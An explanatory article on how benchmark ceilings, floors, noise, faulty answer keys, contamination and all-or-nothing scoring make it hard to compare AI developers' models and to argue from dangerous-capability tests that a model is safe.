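# Benchmark saturation and floor effects in comparisons of AI developers' models

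## Capability tests, ceilings and floors

A benchmark compares AI models using a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the share of items a model gets right. A benchmark measures well only over a certain range of ability. Models above that range all score near the top and models below it all score near the bottom, so within either group the scores don't show which model is more capable. Psychologists call these ceiling effects and floor effects. AI researchers usually call ceiling effects saturation.

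Saturation is common and now comes quickly. Stanford's AI Index for 2026, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), reports that tests their makers expected to stay hard for years now last only months. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found that on 29 of them, the differences between the leading models' scores were well within the noise. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

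### Dangerous-capability tests, thresholds and system cards

Most benchmarks measure things a developer wants its model to do well, such as mathematics or programming, and a high score is good publicity. A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do things that would help cause large-scale harm, such as building weapons or breaking into computer systems, and a high score brings obligations. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". A model would meet this standard by helping a novice past a failed experiment that would otherwise have stopped the project, but not just by reciting virology.

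Because testers can't let a model release a pathogen, they use proxy tasks, which are smaller, safer tasks that stand in for the harmful one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists several forms. A person may mark the model's free-form answers. The model may act as an agent, using software tools to carry out steps that an attack would need. In a human uplift trial, participants attempt a difficult task with the model's help. The simplest form is the hazardous-knowledge test, which asks questions, usually multiple-choice, about knowledge useful for causing such harm.

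The results matter because of capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer's own safety policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could introduce unprecedented new pathways. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also pairs thresholds with the mitigations they call for.

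Developers publish a model's safety test results in a system card, or model card, which is released with the model. In it, they have to relate numerical test scores to capability thresholds defined in words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example. The High threshold in biology concerns meaningful help to novices, and OpenAI hypothesizes that laboratory skill is one of the main things novices lack. It therefore ran four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and set an "indicative threshold" for each based on human experts. One test had 108 short-answer questions about faulty lab protocols. OpenAI gave it to 19 scientists with PhDs and used their 80th-percentile score, 54%, as the indicative threshold. Astra cleared the indicative thresholds on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

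This involves a good deal of judgement. OpenAI could have picked other tests or another percentile, or required four passes out of four. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) points out that even for the ability to find software vulnerabilities, a level could be defined by a test score, by how many vulnerabilities a model finds from a given list, or by a phrase like "high-school level".

### Why outsiders lean on shared tests

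Each developer assesses its own models. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, note that a developer arguably has an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result means more safety work. They looked at eight companies in June 2025 and found no published information from four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) on whether the companies had run biological-risk tests.

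The companies that do publish results often use private tests they designed themselves. Some secrecy is reasonable because the questions could teach something harmful, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that reports consistently gave few examples of test material and little detail about the conditions under which the model was tested. Companies also rarely run their private tests on competitors' models. Ho and Berg judged OpenAI's o4-mini to be broadly as capable as the Anthropic model tested in Anthropic's bioweapons-acquisition trial, but they could not say how o4-mini would have done in that trial.

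A shared public benchmark avoids part of this problem. Every model gets the same questions, a program can mark the answers, and anyone with access to the models can repeat the test. Ho and Berg call benchmarks the only type of evaluation that allows easy numerical comparison across developers and over time. Outside testers also help. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, runs a dashboard that covers nine companies' models over more than three years. But Ho and Berg found that third-party tests were generally less frequent than developers' own, and some did not name the models. Comparisons therefore depend heavily on a few public tests. Two of the three that Ho and Berg saw most often in biology were already largely saturated.

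### Ceiling, floor and headroom

A test's ceiling is the highest score a model can get on it in practice. The ceiling is often below 100% because some of the answer key is wrong. If 8 of 200 answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 96%.

The floor is the lowest informative score. It is zero on open tasks, where the model has to produce a working result, and the guessing rate on multiple-choice tests. The guessing rate is the average score from picking answers at random, which is 25% with four options. Some question formats lower the guessing rate. SecureBio's virology test gives four to ten statements per question and awards credit only for choosing exactly the true ones, so a random guess succeeds about one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten.

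Headroom is the distance between the best score so far and the ceiling. Discriminating power is a test's ability to show a real difference between two models as a score difference larger than noise. The usual measure of that noise is the standard error, which is how much a score typically varies by chance because the test has a finite number of questions. Discriminating power can vary a lot within one test. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology tasks are no longer very informative, while a "discriminating frontier" of tasks still is.

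Psychologists encountered floor and ceiling effects long before AI researchers did. If preschool children take an IQ test designed for adults, many of them will score near the lowest score it can report, which is about 40 on most such tests. The children still differ from one another, but the test has too few easy items to measure the differences. Most of them can score well above the floor on a test written for young children. Ceilings cause the same problem at the top of the scale. An exam on which half the class gets full marks can't rank the best students, though it may still be a good check that they learned the material.

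Here is an invented example with four developers' models, A to D, and three tests.

| Model | Test 1: 200 four-option questions (floor 25%, ceiling 96%) | Test 2: 40 open hacking tasks (floor 0%, ceiling 100%) | Test 3: 200 short-answer questions (floor 0%, ceiling 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 0% | 71% |
| B | 95% | 0% | 58% |
| C | 94% | 2.5% | 44% |
| D | 93% | 0% | 30% |

Each test has a different leader, so three of the four companies could announce that their model came first, but only A's claim would be well supported. B's lead over A on Test 1 is two questions out of 200, and the standard error of each score there is between 1.5 and 2 percentage points. C's lead on Test 2 is a single solved task. On Test 3, the gaps between adjacent models are 13 or 14 points, more than two and a half times the standard error of the difference (about 5 points), so the order A, B, C, D is very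 unlikely to be due to chance.

Tests 1 and 2 still provide information about each model's level. Test 1 shows that all four models know nearly all of its material, and Test 2 shows that none of them could reliably do its tasks under the conditions of the test. But the table gives no reason to think that A and D are equals, though a reader who saw only the first two columns might conclude that they are.

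### Human level, ceiling, saturation and stagnation

People often run these four together, and they come apart in practice.

Human performance can fall anywhere on a test's scale, so a model can exceed it and still be far from the maximum score. For example, 36 expert virologists averaged 22.1% on SecureBio's test, while GPT-6 Astra scored about 56%. Akhtar and colleagues leave human baselines out of their definition of saturation, partly because good ones are hard to get and partly because models that have all passed human level may still differ measurably from each other.

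A single model can reach a test's ceiling while its rivals remain below it. If one model scores 96% on Test 1 and its rivals score between 60% and 80%, the test still separates the leader from the rest, though it may understate the leader's advantage.

A test is saturated when the differences between the top models are too small to establish statistically and their scores are near the ceiling. It is stagnant when the differences are too small to establish but the scores are well below the ceiling. Test 1 is saturated. Test 2 is an extreme case of stagnation, with every model at the floor, but a test on which four models all scored around 45% would also be stagnant. Akhtar and colleagues give several possible causes of stagnation: the models may share a weakness, the test may be too noisy or too insensitive, or it may contain faults. A new kind of model can also score clearly above the others,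 and the test then distinguishes between models again.

In practice, it is hard to distinguish saturation from stagnation without knowing where the ceiling is. Four models at 80% look stagnant if the ceiling is 100%, but saturated if a fifth of the tasks are broken. Akhtar and colleagues concede that reliable estimates of ceilings and noise are rare. They also insist that saturation is neutral in itself. Saturation of a valid test may simply mean that models have mastered the skill it measures.

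### The rule-out argument

Developers have mostly used tests of dangerous capabilities to argue that their models have not mastered them. In a rule-out argument, they infer that a model lacks a dangerous ability because it scores low on a test of it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes arguments from inability as the core of safety cases up to that time.

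Testers can argue that a model is unable to do a harmful task by showing that it fails a proxy task, which anyone able to do the harmful task could also do. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies this argument to hacking. Its proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges (exercises in breaking into practice systems), and its pass marks correspond to the abilities of different kinds of attacker. As *Declare and Justify* (2024) explains, the argument depends on success at the proxy being necessary for success at the dangerous task. If a model could cause the harm without being able to do the proxy task, the argument fails.

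An easy test can also help rule out a dangerous capability but can't establish one. If every model that could help build a weapon would pass an easy biology quiz, then a failure is reassuring, but a pass doesn't show that a model is dangerous, since plenty of harmless models would pass too. Ho and Berg say that poor results on the biology benchmarks are a good sign and that good results are "highly ambiguous". *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* gives the example of models that score in the top 1% of Biology Olympiad contestants. Some people take such a score to mean that AI could soon teach terrorists to make a deadly flu, while others take it to mean that the models are good at repeating what they have read, and the score is consistent with both interpretations.

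When a test is harder than the harmful task, a pass is alarming, but a failure is only weak evidence of safety because the model might still be able to do the harmful task.

Even a low score on an easy test is reassuring only if the testers got the model to perform at its best. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests establish a lower bound on ability, not an upper one. They cite GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one class of software flaw at first and 71% after other researchers built better tools around it. Refusals can also hide ability. On one of OpenAI's four laboratory tests, Astra's raw score was below the threshold, but it passed when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. As a partial remedy, *Safety Cases* (2024) suggests briefly training the model on the proxy tasks to see whether it still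 fails.

When a model reaches the ceiling of an easy test, its developer can no longer use the test to rank the model or to argue that it is safe. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* raises this problem with OpenAI's o3, which did well on one biology test that OpenAI described as reaching saturation and matched or beat the experts on three others. OpenAI still placed the model below its High threshold, without explaining why, according to the critique. By February 2026, Anthropic was writing that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

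A developer can respond by treating its model as past the lower threshold and arguing that it is still below the next one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, and argues only that it falls short on novel ones. This argument requires harder tests because the question is now whether the model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers, as *Review of the CB risk determination* explains about an earlier Anthropic model.

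In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. A perfect score on a public exploit-writing benchmark did not settle the matter, because the model might have seen the answers in training, a problem known as contamination. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities and had experts try the model against a hardened browser and operating system. In September, the company declared that Astra had met the Critical threshold.

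## How scores bunch near a test's ceiling

Near a test's ceiling, models of quite different ability can get almost the same score, even on a long test with no faulty questions.

### The noise in a score

The questions on a test are a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out how different. Suppose a model has a probability s of correctly answering a question from this larger pool. Its mark on one question is 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of s(1 − s). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

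SE(s) = √(s(1 − s)/n)

In practice, testers put the observed score in place of s. The standard error of the difference between models A and B combines the two:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

If two models are equally able, the gap between their scores will be less than 1.96 times its standard error about 95% of the time, so people usually treat a larger gap as a real difference.

The biology part of WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), has 1,273 multiple-choice questions. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick, 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b and 83.2% for Qwen3-Coder. The standard error is about 1 point for each score and about 1.4 points for the difference between any two. Maverick's lead over gpt-oss-120b is negligible, but its lead over Qwen3-Coder is a little over twice the standard error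 and probably real. The 95% intervals around Maverick's and Qwen3-Coder's scores still overlap slightly, so overlapping intervals don't show that two models are tied.

A tester who has both models' answers to every question can compare them more precisely. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so subtracting their marks question by question cancels some of the luck in which questions the test includes. If r is the correlation between the two models' marks, the standard error of the gap becomes √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r·SE(A)·SE(B)). With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap between Maverick and Qwen3-Coder would fall from 1.4 points to 1.0. Outsiders who have only the published totals can't do this calculation.

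The simple formula also assumes that questions are independent, which they often aren't. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's 2026 finding that the standard errors from typical testing pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. The true ones are therefore roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large, so published error bars are best read as minimums.

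### Why less noise doesn't help

Under this formula, the noise is greatest at a score of 50% and shrinks towards zero as the score approaches 100%. On 1,273 questions, the standard error is 1.4 points at 50% and 0.28 points at 99%. If noise were all that mattered, a test would work best when models had nearly mastered it.

In *SimGuide*, Shah (2026) tested models on a benchmark of 47 planning tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had perfect marks on 35 of them. Shah calculated the smallest improvement the benchmark could reliably detect for each model, and Claude's was the smallest because its marks hardly varied. When Shah added worked examples to the prompts, Llama 3.3 70B's score rose by 0.094 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Claude's rose by 0.002. The examples may have been useless to Claude, or Claude may have had almost no room to improve. When a model scores near the ceiling, Shah recommends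 looking at the number of perfect marks instead of the detection limits.

What the noise calculation leaves out is how much a real difference in ability changes the score. That takes an item response model, which gives the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. The simplest is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. If θ is the ability and b the difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is

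P = 1/(1 + e^(b − θ)), or equivalently ln(P/(1 − P)) = θ − b

The left side of the second version is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. One extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1, and one more unit raises them to about 2.72 to 1, a score of 73%. A model that scores 95% has odds of 19 to 1, and the same gain raises them to about 52 to 1, a score of only 98%.

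More generally, if all the questions are equally hard, a small gain in ability raises the score by s(1 − s) times the gain. This multiplier is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. The noise shrinks too, but only with the square root of s(1 − s). Dividing the noise by the multiplier gives the uncertainty about the model's ability:

SE(θ) = 1/√(n·s(1 − s))

So the noise in the score falls near the ceiling, while the uncertainty about ability rises. The table shows this for a test of 1,273 equally hard questions. The last two columns compare each model with another that is half a unit more able.

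| Score | Standard error of the score | Uncertainty about ability | Score of a model half a unit more able | Gap divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.40 points | 0.06 | 62.2% | 6.3 |
| 90% | 0.84 points | 0.09 | 93.7% | 3.4 |
| 97% | 0.48 points | 0.16 | 98.2% | 1.9 |
| 99% | 0.28 points | 0.28 | 99.4% | 1.1 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row. It is unmistakable when the weaker model scores 50%, but at 97% it just misses the usual cut-off of 1.96 for statistical significance. At 50%, the weaker model gets about 636 questions wrong and the stronger one about 481. At 99%, they get about 13 and 8 wrong, so a few lucky guesses could erase the difference. A tester would need about 32,000 questions to measure ability as precisely at 99% as 1,273 questions do at 50%.

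Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which makes them less precise at any given score than tests whose questions are equally hard. A question provides the most information about a model's ability when the model has about an even chance of getting it right, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains, and very little when the result is nearly certain. A model might score 90% by answering a thousand easy questions almost perfectly and about half of 273 hard ones. Because the easy questions add almost no information, the uncertainty about the model's ability is 0.12, instead of the 0.09 it would be if all the questions were equally hard. The advantage of including hard questions is that models take longer to reach the ceiling.

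Tests commonly include questions that every model gets right. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, has 380 multiple-choice questions, 31 of which all 21 models answered correctly. These questions raise every score by the same amount, so they don't help rank the models.

The top scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, are too close together to clearly separate the models. In September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page listed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI at 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. First and third place were about one and a half questions apart, while the standard error of their difference was about 2.2 points, or more than four questions. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page has since listed GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, which is still not clearly different from the other three scores.

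### Wrong and ambiguous answer keys

Models' scores on GPQA may also be closer to the ceiling than they look, because faulty questions can hold the ceiling below 100%. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) divides faulty questions into three kinds: ambiguous questions, questions with wrong answer keys, and questions with grading faults, where the marking program rejects a correct answer because of its format.

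The best-known audit is of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts check 100 questions from each subject and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test was faulty. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of the 100 questions. Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on the original virology questions and 93% on the sound ones, and moved from 16th place to first. The change in its score is convincing, but the change in rank is less so because only 43 sound questions remained, which put a model at 93% just one question ahead of a model at 91%.

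Error rates in other audits vary widely:

- *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-language model, reports that wrong keys limit scores on ArabicMMLU to about 96%. Its own audit removed 6.0% of the 15,675 questions in a related test of Arabic dialects.
- Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge. They passed 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Average scores rose by only 7 to 10 points on the revised test, so many of the repairs can't have affected the marking much.
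- OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, are broken. The best model had already passed 80.3% of the public tasks, so some of the broken ones must be passable.
- EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) covers a December study of 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The 63 wrong keys are about 1.2% of the 5,406 questions in the study. This is probably an undercount, because a wrong key that the models agreed with would not have caused a dispute.

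To save experts' time, most benchmark audits start with questions that strong models get "wrong". As *Jais 3* acknowledges, this misses any fault in a question that all the selected models get "right".

Wrong answer keys also make models harder to separate below the ceiling. Suppose two models would score 97% and 99% on 1,273 sound questions. The gap is 3.6 times its standard error, easily enough to tell them apart. If 6.5% of the keys are wrong and both models lose those marks, their scores fall to 90.7% and 92.6%. The gap barely changes, but scores near 90% are noisier than scores near 100%, so it is now only 1.7 times its standard error. Comparing the models question by question would restore most of the lost precision, since both miss the same faulty questions.

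Some wrong answer keys favour weaker models. On a four-option question with a wrong key, a model that knows the answer scores zero, while a model that guesses has a 25% chance of a mark. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for wrong keys by looking for questions that more able models were more likely to get "wrong", across 114 models and seven benchmarks. A panel of strong models judged that 95% of the 200 questions flagged most strongly had wrong keys.

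Marking errors can create or hide gaps between developers' models. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of six physics tests by physicists. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 26.5%, Claude Fable 5 39.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.5%, but the marking program often rejected correct formulas written in an equivalent form. After corrections, the three models scored 90.2%, 87.6% and 89.9%, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 20 points to 2.6. On CritPt, a harder test written by experts, corrections widened GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Gemini from about 15 points to 33.

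For PHYBench and three of the other tests, though, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. They could remove faulty questions that had lowered its score but not those that had lowered only its rivals' scores, which biases the corrected scores somewhat in its favour. The evidence that the original PHYBench gap was false is much stronger than the evidence for the new ranking.

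Bad answer keys don't account for all of a top model's remaining mistakes. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up questions from 15 popular benchmarks and found that faulty keys had been hiding genuine mistakes by leading models, including some on primary-school maths problems.

### How weaker models catch up on the test alone

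Models may converge on a high score because they have all learned the material. But there are three common ways for a weaker model to reach a stronger one's score without matching its ability.

One cause of this bunching is contamination. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many test questions and their answers are published. *MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this has made contamination of tests like MMLU inevitable. Suppose a model can work out a fraction k of the answers and has memorised a fraction m of the test, spread evenly over easy and hard questions. It scores k + m(1 − k). A model that can work out 70% of the answers and has memorised two-thirds of the test scores 90%, the same as an uncontaminated model that can work out 90%. If both have memorised two-thirds, they score 90% and 97%, so a real gap of 20 points shrinks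 to 7.

Contamination is hard to prove from scores, but a model that matches many wrong answer keys has probably learned the key. Gema and colleagues found that in law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on MMLU's faulty questions as on its sound ones. This may indicate contamination, though some of the faulty questions were merely unclear and still had a correct key. More strikingly, Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a small model built to grade other models' answers, matched 78% of the wrong keys they detected, compared with 38% for similar models. It also ranked highly on the leaderboard of one of the benchmarks involved.

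Ansari and colleagues' results are also consistent with contamination. On the three physics tests drawn from public sources, every model's corrected score was between 85% and 95%. On the three with original questions written by experts, corrected scores ranged from 55% to 88%. But the expert tests were also harder, which could explain the lower scores even if no answers had leaked. Akhtar and colleagues also found that keeping test data private did little to prevent saturation, so contamination can't be the whole explanation.

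Scores also bunch when developers repeatedly optimise against a fixed test. "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard," writes Lambert (2026) in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*. Hill-climbing here means making changes and keeping those that raise the score. Some of the gain is luck. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 90%, tests them all on the same 198 questions and publishes the best result. If the versions' errors are independent, the best will score about 94%, the same as a rival with a true accuracy of 94% that was tested once. Versions of one model share many errors, so the real boost is usually smaller. But near a ceiling, a point or two can be the entire gap between developers.

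The developer may also train the model on material that closely resembles the test. This produces real skill, but perhaps only in a narrow area. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that any benchmark is specific and finite, and that people routinely draw much too general conclusions from it. Two models can answer MMLU-style questions equally well but differ greatly in how well they use the same knowledge. Land and Bikel couldn't tell whether Skywork's odd results came from leaked answers or from this kind of over-optimisation, since both produce the same pattern in a model's answers.

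On multiple-choice tests, a model can also sometimes guess the answer from the options alone. The correct option may be the longest or the most carefully worded, or the wrong ones may be implausible. Researchers have found such shortcuts in WMDP. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest with a success rate g, it scores k + g(1 − k). With blind guessing among four options, models that know 70% and 90% of the material score 77.5% and 92.5%. If they can always rule out two options, they score 85% and 95%. If the wording lets them guess correctly nine times in ten, they score 97% and 99%, and a 198-question test can't reliably tell them apart.

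### What a perfect score bounds

The standard-error formula gives zero for a score of 100%, even though some uncertainty remains. A better approach is to find the error rates that could plausibly have produced a perfect score. A model with a true error rate of p gets n independent questions right with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability drops below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n, so a perfect score on 1,273 questions suggests a true error rate below about 0.24%. The limit is 1.5% for 198 questions and about 7% for 40.

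These are limits on the error rate for questions of the same kind, asked in the same way. They set a minimum for the model's ability but no maximum, because any more able model would probably have got a perfect score too. Two models with perfect scores could therefore be almost equal in ability or very different.

A near-perfect average can also hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on tasks that people find easy. The top five models succeeded on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but they averaged only 85.8% when a model had to succeed on all four attempts at a family of related tasks. Repetition alone accounts for much of this drop, since a model that succeeds 97% of the time will succeed four times in a row only about 89% of the time if its failures are independent. Still, a small error rate on single answers could matter a great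 deal in a task with many steps.

All of this holds only if the model worked out the answers itself, which is why OpenAI did not treat Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, the public exploit-writing test, as conclusive. If a test's answer key contains errors, a perfect score is a warning sign. To score 100% on ArabicMMLU, a model would have to match the key's wrong answer on about one question in 25.

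## How scores near zero hide differences

Scores also bunch at the bottom of a test. This floor is the score expected from guessing on multiple-choice tests and zero on open tasks, and the two floors create different problems.

### The guessing floor

Rearranging the earlier formula for a score that includes guesses, s = k + c(1 − k), gives the usual correction for guessing, where s is the score, c the guessing rate and k the fraction of the answers that the model knows:

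k = (s − c)/(1 − c)

With four options, the chance c of guessing correctly is 25%. A model that can answer none of the questions without guessing then scores 25% on average, one that can answer a fifth scores 40%, and one that can answer half scores 62.5%.

The correction gives a better idea of a model's level, but it doesn't make two models easier to tell apart, because it enlarges the noise by the same factor as the gap between their scores. If two models score 28% and 34% on 200 questions, the corrected figures are 4% and 12%, which makes the second model seem to know three times as much. The gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error both before and after the correction.

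Guessing also makes this floor noisier than the ceiling. A score of 25% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. To distinguish a model that knows 5% of the material from one that knows none, a tester would need roughly 1,100 four-option questions. About 120 open tasks would be enough, because the first model would solve about six and the second would solve none.

The formula assumes blind guessing. A model that can always rule out two of the four options will score 50% without being sure of any answer, and its corrected score will be the same as if it knew a third of the answers and guessed blindly on the rest.

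### Zero successes on open tasks

Lucky guesses are rare on open tasks, so a single success can be informative. A score of zero is much less informative. Zero out of ten is compatible with any true success rate up to about 26% (a one-sided 95% limit), because a model with a 26% success rate would still fail all ten about 5% of the time (0.74^10). The same calculation gives the upper limit on the error rate after a perfect score.

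Two models with true success rates of 2% and 15% would both score zero on ten tasks about 16% of the time (0.98^10 × 0.85^10). Even if their scores differ, ten tasks are rarely enough to show which model is better. If one model scores zero, the other has to solve at least five of the ten for the difference to be significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts.

Small success rates matter if someone can keep trying. A model that succeeds 2% of the time will usually score zero out of ten, but it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

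Rankings near the floor can also mislead. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The paper that introduced it, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), advises against treating scores below 5% as meaningful, because crude tricks and chance can produce them. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both scored 3.0%, but they had scored 53.0% and 34.5% on the easier ARC-AGI-1. Icecuber, a program from a 2020 competition, scored 1.6% and OpenAI's o1-pro scored 0.9%, although o1-pro did better than Icecuber on ARC-AGI-1.

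### Long tasks scored all or nothing

Many dangerous-capability tests consist of long chains of steps, and a model gets credit only if it completes the whole chain. If a task has ten steps and a model completes each with probability p, independently of the others, it finishes the task with probability p^10. Here is what that does to a test of 40 such tasks:

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing a task | Chance of scoring zero on all 40 tasks | Average steps completed before the first failure |
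|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.01% | 99.6% | 0.7 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 78% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 11% | 1% | 3.6 |
| 95% | 60% | almost nil | 7.6 |

Raising the success rate per step from 40% to 60% is a large improvement, but models at both levels will probably score zero. Raising it from 80% to 95% increases the score from 11% to 60%. A tester who recorded only finished tasks would see a long run of zeros and then a sudden jump, even if reliability per step had risen steadily.

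In real tasks, some steps are much harder than others, and a model that notices a mistake can often go back and fix it.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones acquire it suddenly and unpredictably. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Their explanation is essentially the calculation above. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is right, so a smooth rise in accuracy per digit produces a sharp rise in the share of correct sums.

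"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric. The tests used OpenAI's GPT-3 family on multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. The share of correct answers seemed to jump in the larger models, but the improvement was smooth when measured by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. The paper also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

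Several replies found jumps that a change of metric doesn't remove:

- *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval. It scored them by the probability they gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually. Performance still took off only after the models' error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level.
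- *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained to add numbers that differed only in their random starting conditions. Their results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation.
- *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to tasks such as modular arithmetic where jumps remain under continuous metrics. It also objects to the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not count as a case of it.

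All-or-nothing scoring probably accounts for many of the reported jumps, but given the replies, it is unlikely to account for all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump still appears after changes to the metric, the prompt and the selection of test items.

The dispute matters for safety testing because it affects how much warning testers can expect. If the metric creates the jump, testers can anticipate it by scoring individual steps, but finer scoring may not help much if the ability itself appears suddenly. A jump that comes only from the metric can still be dangerous, because many harms are all-or-nothing too. For example, an attacker may gain little from completing nine of the ten steps needed to take over a network.

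### Measuring below the floor

The most direct remedy is to run more attempts. If a model fails all 300 of its independent attempts, its true success rate is probably below 1%. But if it made 30 attempts at each of ten tasks, that limit applies only to those tasks, and the model might do better on others of the same kind.

Testers can also give partial credit. METR (2024) argued for a continuous, evenly spaced measure of dangerous capability instead of a single threshold, partly because such a measure would show how close a developer is to needing new safeguards.

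The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts the steps that models complete in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to finish the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first to finish, in three of its ten attempts. Every earlier model had a completion rate of zero, but Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps, against 22 for Mythos Preview. The step counts therefore showed substantial ability before any model finished.

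Step counts can mislead because the steps aren't equally hard, and a model that gets stuck early can't show its skill at later steps. Mythos Preview failed AISI's other simulation, an attack on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the failure is little evidence of how well it could attack the industrial systems themselves. A newer version of the model finished that simulation in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

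In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used milestones to estimate success rates that were too low to observe directly. The tester starts the model at each milestone as if it had already completed the earlier ones, then multiplies the success rates. If a model passes each of four milestones 30% of the time, the estimate for the whole task is 0.8%. A tester who ran only the whole task would need about 120 runs, on average, to see one success.

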